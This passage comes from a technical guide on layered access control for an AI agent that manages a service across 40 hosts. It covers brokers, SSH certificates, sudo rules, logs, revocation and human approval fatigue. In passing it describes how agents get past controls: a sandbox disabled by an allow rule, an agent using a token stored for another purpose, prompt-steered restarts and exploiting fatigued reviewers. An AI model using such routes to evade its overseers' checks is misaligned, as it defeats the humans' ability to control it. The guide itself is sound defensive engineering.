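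The device and the server must divide a command in the same way, and Dahm and colleagues require administrators to make sure that both interpret the fields consistently. Oracle's *TACACS+ Authorization Command & Arguments Boundary* describes an Oracle device that put everything the user typed into the command field and sent no real arguments, until a new setting made it separate the command from its arguments. A server rule that expected only a command name in that field wouldn't match such a request, so a command the rule was meant to forbid might pass.

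The original protocol also protects its messages poorly. It disguises them with a method based on the old hash function MD5. This method doesn't detect changes, so someone on the network could alter a request or reply. *Terminal Access Controller Access-Control System Plus (TACACS+) over TLS 1.3* (Dahm, Heasley and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with modern encryption and requires both sides to prove their identity. Clients may not fall back to an unprotected connection. An administrator who builds such a system today should use this version.

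### A demonstration with network devices

*Beyond MCP*, by the software and network engineering company CodiLime, describes a demonstration the company built for an agent that manages network devices through MCP. The demonstration combines a broker and short-lived certificates with decisions made centrally.

For each tool call, the broker obtains a certificate that is valid for 60 seconds and specifies the user's role, such as viewer, operator or administrator, but not a command. On the device, a forced command starts a validator, which rejects any string containing characters outside a permitted set. The validator then queries a TACACS+ server to check whether that role may run the command. If the server denies the request or doesn't respond, the device doesn't run the command.

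CodiLime tests the combination by deliberately mislabeling a tool in the broker. The tool sends raw commands and should require permission to make changes, but the wrong label lets anyone with read permission call it. When an operator uses it to try to open a router's configuration mode, the broker permits the call. The TACACS+ server, which checks commands against a separate list on the device side, refuses the command because the operator's role doesn't include configuration.

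This is a single constructed example with no attack rates. The same mistake would have had worse results with an administrator's login, because the administrator role permits every command. The operator's rules also permit `ip` with any arguments, including some that change network settings, so the device account's own rights would have to prevent such changes.

CodiLime acknowledges that the extra steps slow each call and that an outage of the signing service or the TACACS+ server would block commands. It also warns that the broker's rules and the TACACS+ rules could diverge, and suggests keeping both in one policy engine. That would keep them consistent, but a wrong rule could then affect both layers.

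### Datadog's restricted shell

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, offers a combination for agents that need to investigate unfamiliar faults. It has a central service that forwards commands and a restricted shell, rshell, on each host. Datadog's *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)* explains how a command reaches the host:

1. The agent calls a tool on Datadog's MCP server.
2. Datadog's central service forwards the command to a program that the customer has installed on the host.
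3. rshell, which is part of that program, interprets the command and runs it with its own built-in versions of tools such as `cat` and `grep`.
4. The output returns through the central service to the agent.

rshell supports pipes, loops and many other shell features, but it doesn't pass the text to Bash or another shell on the host. The program that checks the command therefore also carries it out, which removes the mismatch that ParseGap measures. The built-in tools also leave out some dangerous options. The version of `sort`, for example, can't write its output to a file.

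Datadog controls the list of permitted commands centrally and can switch off a single command if it finds a security problem. On the host, the customer can restrict the commands and directories further. The host's settings can't add a command that the central list lacks, so in practice the agent can run only the commands that both permit. If the central list permits 30 commands and the host's settings allow only two of them, `cat` and `grep`, the agent can run those two. If Datadog then switches off `grep`, only `cat` remains.

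Customers have this protection against a mistake or an intruder in the central service only if they use the host settings. By default, Datadog manages the permitted directories centrally.

Datadog's claims that rshell has no write access, can't run other programs on the host and has no outgoing network access need some qualification. The software library's documentation, *rshell* (2026), describes an optional "remediation mode" that can write to files in directories marked as writable. Some built-in commands read system information outside the permitted directories, so a customer can't use the directory list to hide the host's network connections, for example. The documentation also mentions a `ping` command, which has to send network packets, although Datadog blocks some of its uses.

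Datadog describes rshell as returning command output through the central service, so a customer should assume that any log lines the agent reads leave the host. Datadog nevertheless advertises the feature, which is in preview, as working "without SSH access or sending any data from the host".

rshell has no built-in command for restarting a service. For that, Datadog offers scripts that the customer writes in advance, and Datadog's *Run script* explains that a privileged command such as `systemctl restart` works only if the customer grants the necessary permissions to the runner's account on the host. A separate setting in Datadog's *Use private actions* lists the actions that the runner may perform at all. The `shop` administrator could therefore offer the restart as one fixed script, with a sudo rule for that script alone.

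### Approval must never loosen another layer

A request that one layer approves should still go to the next check, and the approval should not loosen that check. Otherwise the permitted requests are no longer the intersection of what the two layers allow, and a single mistaken approval can defeat both. The allow rule in Codex CLI broke this principle because, as Li found, it switched off the sandbox.

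Miller applies the principle to certificates. If a server forbids port forwarding for anyone whose certificate was signed by a certain key, a certificate that permits forwarding shouldn't turn it back on. By the same standard, an unrestricted session in *agent-ssh* is acceptable if the host still limits the account, but dangerous if the approval also gives access to a more powerful account.

A strict sandbox can prevent an agent from finishing its task unless it allows exceptions. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) studies an arrangement in which a sandbox blocks network access and a separate component on the host restores it for approved requests. If that component wrongly approves a request, the sandbox's protection is lost for that request.

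An administrator can limit this risk by setting an outer boundary that no approval can change. For a sandbox, that could be a short list of network destinations. An approval may open one of them for a single request, but adding a destination to the list requires a separate change by someone with different credentials. A sudo rule fits this pattern if it names one exact command. That command runs with root's rights, but the broker can't extend the rule.

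When the administrator approves a third restart of `shop`, this raises only the broker's limit. The `restart-shop` script still will not restart the service if it is healthy. If a healthy service needs a restart after a configuration change, a person does it from their own account, so the agent needs no exception to the health check.

### Where each rule belongs for `shop`

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes two deliberately overlapping sets of limits for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. A gateway checks each tool call against one set, and the Kubernetes server that carries out changes enforces the other. The gateway can refuse a call earlier and has more context for the decision, but an agent can't bypass the server's check.

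For `shop`, the same approach puts rules that depend on the agent's identity, the task or the state of other hosts at the broker, and rules about accounts, files or the state of one service on the host. The broker and the host should both enforce the list of operations and the log limit, since each can check them exactly.

| Rule | Where | How |
|---|---|---|
| Permit only status, log and restart | Both | Three broker tools, wrapper with 502 permitted strings |
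| Show between 1 and 500 log lines | Both | Broker schema, number check in the wrapper |
| Permit restarts only for certain agents and people | Broker | Token and policy |
| Permit only what the current task needs | Broker | Task rules that narrow the administrator's list |
| Permit two restarts in ten minutes, then ask a person | Broker | Counter and approval of one exact request |
| Remove known secrets from the log | Broker | Output filter |
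| Accept `shopagent` logins only from the broker and only for the wrapper | Host | Key options, `ForceCommand` and firewall |
| Give root's rights only to the restart script | Host | sudo rule for `restart-shop` without arguments |
| Refuse to restart a healthy service, or the same host twice in ten minutes | Host | Checks in `restart-shop` |
| Block outgoing connections and unnecessary file access | Host | Firewall, file permissions and Landlock |
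| Prevent the agent from reaching the hosts directly | Agent's machine and network | No host keys, connections only to the model and the broker |

The wrapper has to call `restart-shop` instead of `systemctl`, and the sudo rule has to name the script. The old rule that permitted `systemctl restart shop` must be removed, because `shopagent` could otherwise use it to skip the health check.

With these rules, an attacker who steers the agent can restart at most two hosts in ten minutes without a person's approval, and only hosts where `shop` has already stopped answering. An attacker who also found a stray key for `shopagent` and a way to connect from the broker's address could exceed the limit of two, but couldn't restart a healthy service.

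## Maintaining the rules, the logs and the service

To lower the log limit from 500 lines to 300, the administrator would edit one schema at the broker, but with host rules would have to change the wrapper on 40 machines, one of which may be off for repair that day. However, the broker is an extra service, which host rules don't need, and somebody has to patch, back up and monitor it for as long as the agent is in use.

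If the host and the broker both enforce a limit, a stricter limit applies to requests through the broker as soon as the broker has it, and the hosts can be updated afterward. A looser limit should go to the hosts first, because otherwise they will refuse requests that the broker already permits.

### Keeping 40 hosts the same

Every host has its own copy of the wrapper, the `Match` block, the key file, the sudo rule and the firewall rule. The copies start to differ when a host misses an update, or when a colleague edits one during an outage and forgets to change it back. A steered agent can send requests to any host, so one incorrect copy is enough to cause trouble.

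Configuration management tools such as Ansible and Puppet store the intended files in one place and can reapply them on a schedule, which undoes local edits to those files. They usually don't change files they aren't set up to manage, so an extra sudo rule in a separate file can survive. The administrator should therefore also check the settings in effect by running `sshd -T -C` and `sudo -l -U shopagent` on all 40 hosts and comparing the output.

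Hosts can also look up rules centrally. Debian's *sudoers.ldap(5)* describes storing sudo's rules in LDAP, a directory service that many machines can query. sudo makes two or three queries each time it runs, so administrators don't have to update a file on each host. The SSH server can look up keys through `AuthorizedKeysCommand`, but according to *sshd_config(5)*, it checks the local key files first and runs the command only if it finds no match. A forgotten local key therefore still works after the administrator removes it from the central list. Setting `AuthorizedKeysFile` to `none` prevents this. Either kind of lookup makes the hosts depend on another server.

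SSH certificates let the administrator add an agent without changing any host, but CodiLime points out that every device still needs the signing service's public key and the script that checks commands.

A broker can also run with outdated rules. Glama's *ssh-mcp* describes an SSH gateway for agents that checks its configuration file every 15 seconds and reloads it if it has changed, but sets up its rate limiter only at start-up. If an administrator tightened the rate limit, the old limit would still apply until the next restart.

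### Withdrawing access

The time needed to cut off an agent depends on where the hosts or the broker check its credentials:

| Arrangement | What the administrator does | When new requests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Blocks the agent's token | At the next call |
| SSH key on each host | Deletes the key from 40 files | When the last host has the change |
| Central key lookup | Deletes the key from one list | At the next login, if no host has a local copy |
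| One-minute certificates | Stops issuing them | Within a minute |
| One-day certificates | Stops issuing them | Within a day, or sooner with a revocation list |

sshd checks a key or certificate at login, so an open connection survives its expiry. This matters if an intruder has taken over the broker and the administrator needs to cut off the broker itself. The gateway that Glama lists keeps idle connections for up to five minutes so that it can reuse them. The administrator would have to end such connections on the hosts as well.

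Miller's draft standard has no way to revoke a certificate, but OpenSSH has its own revocation lists. According to the format description in Android's source code, a list can name certificates by serial number, range of serial numbers or Key ID, a text label inside the certificate. Red Hat's *Revoking an SSH CA Certificate* notes that OpenSSH doesn't distribute these lists, so the administrator again has to update 40 hosts. If sshd can't read the list, it refuses public-key logins for every user. Wrong file permissions could therefore lock the administrators out of all 40 hosts at once, so each new list should go to one host first.

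### What each log shows

The broker's log records who asked for what and what the broker decided, but not what happened on web17 after the broker sent the request. The host's logs record the login, the wrapper's decision and the command that sudo started. An administrator who wants more detail can use the Linux audit system, which *Right to History* (2026) describes as logging system calls in the kernel according to configurable rules.

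If the broker logs in to every host with one key, the host's logs attribute every request to the broker. In CodiLime's example, a device records only that "mcp-agent" connected, whoever initiated the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a person authorized. According to the paper, these calls are more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because they look legitimate.

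CodiLime's remedy is to put the user's name and a session identifier in the certificate's Key ID, which sshd logs at login. The `shop` broker could request a certificate for each call and add the request number to the Key ID. The certificate wouldn't specify a command, so `ForceCommand` would still start the wrapper. If `ExposeAuthInfo` is on, sshd gives the wrapper the path of a file containing the credentials used to log in, so the wrapper can record the request number as well.

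The signing service should check the user's token itself and take the user's name from it. Otherwise, a faulty broker could attribute a request to the wrong person. Even with this check, an intruder on the broker could misuse a token that a real user had just sent.

To find a hostile log line that caused a call, an investigator also needs the text that the agent read beforehand. By default, the gateway returns up to 50,000 bytes of output to the agent but stores at most 4,096 characters in its log, so the log would often omit the hostile line. However, storing all the output would put customer data in the broker's log.

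Each machine also has to send its logs elsewhere quickly, because anyone who can write to a log can remove the evidence, as one of Jing's payloads did. Since version 1.9, sudo can send its records to a central server, according to Arch Linux. ADMIN Magazine's *Save sudo logs on a remote computer* explains that each host needs two settings in its sudoers file. `log_servers` gives the address of the central server and turns on encryption, and `log_server_cabundle` names the file of certificates that sudo uses to verify that server.

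The agent, the broker and `shopagent` should have no permission to change or delete records on that server. The administrator should also test what happens when sudo can't reach the server, because some settings make sudo refuse to run the command.

### One restart in both logs

Suppose an administrator, Alice, asks the agent to restart `shop` on web17, and the broker gives the request the number 4711. In shortened form, the logs might read:

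```
broker  14:02:10  request=4711 user=alice agent=shop-agent
                  restart_service host=web17 decision=permit
web17   14:02:11  sshd: certificate "request=4711,session=82,user=alice"
                  accepted for shopagent from 192.0.2.10
web17   14:02:11  wrapper: request=4711 allowed "restart"
web17   14:02:11  sudo: shopagent ran /usr/local/sbin/restart-shop as root
web17   14:02:14  restart-shop: no answer from shop, restarting
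web17   14:02:16  systemd: shop stopped, shop started
broker  14:02:18  request=4711 result=success status=active
```

The request number links the first three entries and the last. The sudo entry has no number because the sudo rule permits no arguments and sudo starts the script with a fresh environment by default. Its account and time can link it to the wrapper's entry, but only if no other request fits. *ExecWeave* (2026), a system that links agents' tool calls to processes, likewise makes a link when exactly one candidate exists and otherwise leaves the entry unmatched.

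The systemd entry is harder to link because systemd isn't a child of the login that caused the restart. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentLoupe* that existing tracing methods fail when an unrelated process carries out an action, or when the action happens later. Their tool preserves the link by attaching a label to files and sockets. For one service, it is enough for `restart-shop` to write its own entry just before it calls systemd.

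A daily script can compare the broker's logs with the host's. A permitted request with no matching login on the host may mean a failed connection or a lost log entry. A `shopagent` login with no matching broker entry is more serious, because someone may have bypassed the broker. If both entries exist but the operations differ, the broker or the wrapper has a fault.

The comparison must not rely on the agent's own account. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which three independent monitors record what an agent does, and a separate program scores how well the agent's report matches those records.

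### When the broker is down

During a broker outage, `shop` keeps running, so visitors don't notice, but the agent can't check, read or restart anything on any of the 40 hosts. If every restart also needs a signing service and a central decision server, and each of the three is independently available 99.9% of the time, a restart is possible only about 99.7% of the time. Restarts are then unavailable for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine if they need only the broker. CodiLime still thinks devices should refuse commands when they can't reach the decision server, but this makes the server's availability much more important.

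systemd can restart a crashed service by itself, so the administrator should turn this on and rely less on the agent. The broker also has to save its count of recent restarts. If the count returns to zero whenever the broker crashes, an attacker who can crash it can avoid the limit.

People still need a way to log in during an outage, but that emergency access also bypasses the broker. It exists all year, even if people need it for only an hour. The agent at PocketOS used a token that someone had stored for another purpose, and an agent could find an emergency key in a file just as easily.

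The route should belong to named people, because a shared emergency account would hide the user again. These lines in `sshd_config` allow two administrators to log in from one separate machine, 192.0.2.20, which the agent can't reach:

```
AllowUsers shopagent@192.0.2.10 alice@192.0.2.20 ben@192.0.2.20

Match User alice,ben
    AuthenticationMethods publickey,publickey
```

With `AllowUsers`, sshd rejects logins to any account that isn't on the list, so a stray key for root stops working. The second setting requires two different keys. If one of them is on a hardware device that the administrator has to touch, a program that copies a key file can't log in. Every emergency login should alert the other administrator, and the daily comparison should list it until someone records the reason.

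The emergency keys should be in local files, since a login that needs a new certificate would fail if the signing service were down. Even these keys won't work if an unreadable revocation list has blocked all public-key logins, so the administrators need access to the machines' consoles as a last resort.

### When people stop reading approval requests

NVIDIA's warning about developers who approve requests without reading them describes what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

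Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, although most of those commands were probably safe. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

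Anthropic published these figures to support its own product. The testers weren't risking their own systems, so they may have been less careful than an administrator. Even the early rate is low, so fatigue can't be the only cause. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Reviews of real code show a smaller change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's early and late decisions on code submitted by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

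Knowing about the risks of agents doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

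Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent. Those who could write rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 for those who approved each action, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond their requests. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

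Attackers can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests. When the system referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred only 64% of actions. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire this way, so it shows a possible consequence of fatigue but isn't evidence about real people.

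The `shop` agent could easily overload a reviewer. If it checks the status of 40 hosts every five minutes, a reviewer who had to approve every call would make 11,520 decisions a day. If only restarts beyond the limit need approval, there should be very few decisions. To prevent a flood of approval requests, the broker should hold at most one at a time, refuse the rest, and tell the administrator how many it refused.

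The request should also describe the command's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, often because it showed a command but not what the command would do to files. The `shop` broker could write "Restart shop on web17 and disconnect its current customers", followed by the result of its own health check.

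### Tests after a rule change

A verdict of "refused" is only a log entry, and the command may have run anyway. Each test therefore needs a check on the host, such as whether the main process of `shop` still has the same process number. The requests that should fail come first:

| Test | Expected result | Check on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Send `stop` and `log 501` directly to the wrapper | Wrapper refuses | `shop` has the same process number, and no log program started |
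| Log in from the agent's machine, with a revoked key, and as root | SSH server refuses | No new session |
| Restart a healthy `shop` through the broker | `restart-shop` refuses | Same process number |
| Request a third restart within ten minutes | Broker waits for approval | No new `shopagent` login |
| Request the status and 500 log lines through the broker | Both permit | Correct output, one login for each request, same process number |
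| Restart a `shop` that has stopped answering | Both permit | New process number, and `shop` answers again |

The restart tests should run on a spare host with the same configuration, because they interrupt the service if a rule is wrong. The other tests can run on all 40 hosts, which will also show whether any host missed the update. For the direct wrapper test, the tester needs the broker's key or a temporary certificate, and must connect from an address the hosts accept.

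The administrators should test the limit of two restarts with real requests, even if nobody changed it, because a broker may load the new file and keep the old limit. About twice a year, they should also stop the broker and try the emergency route.
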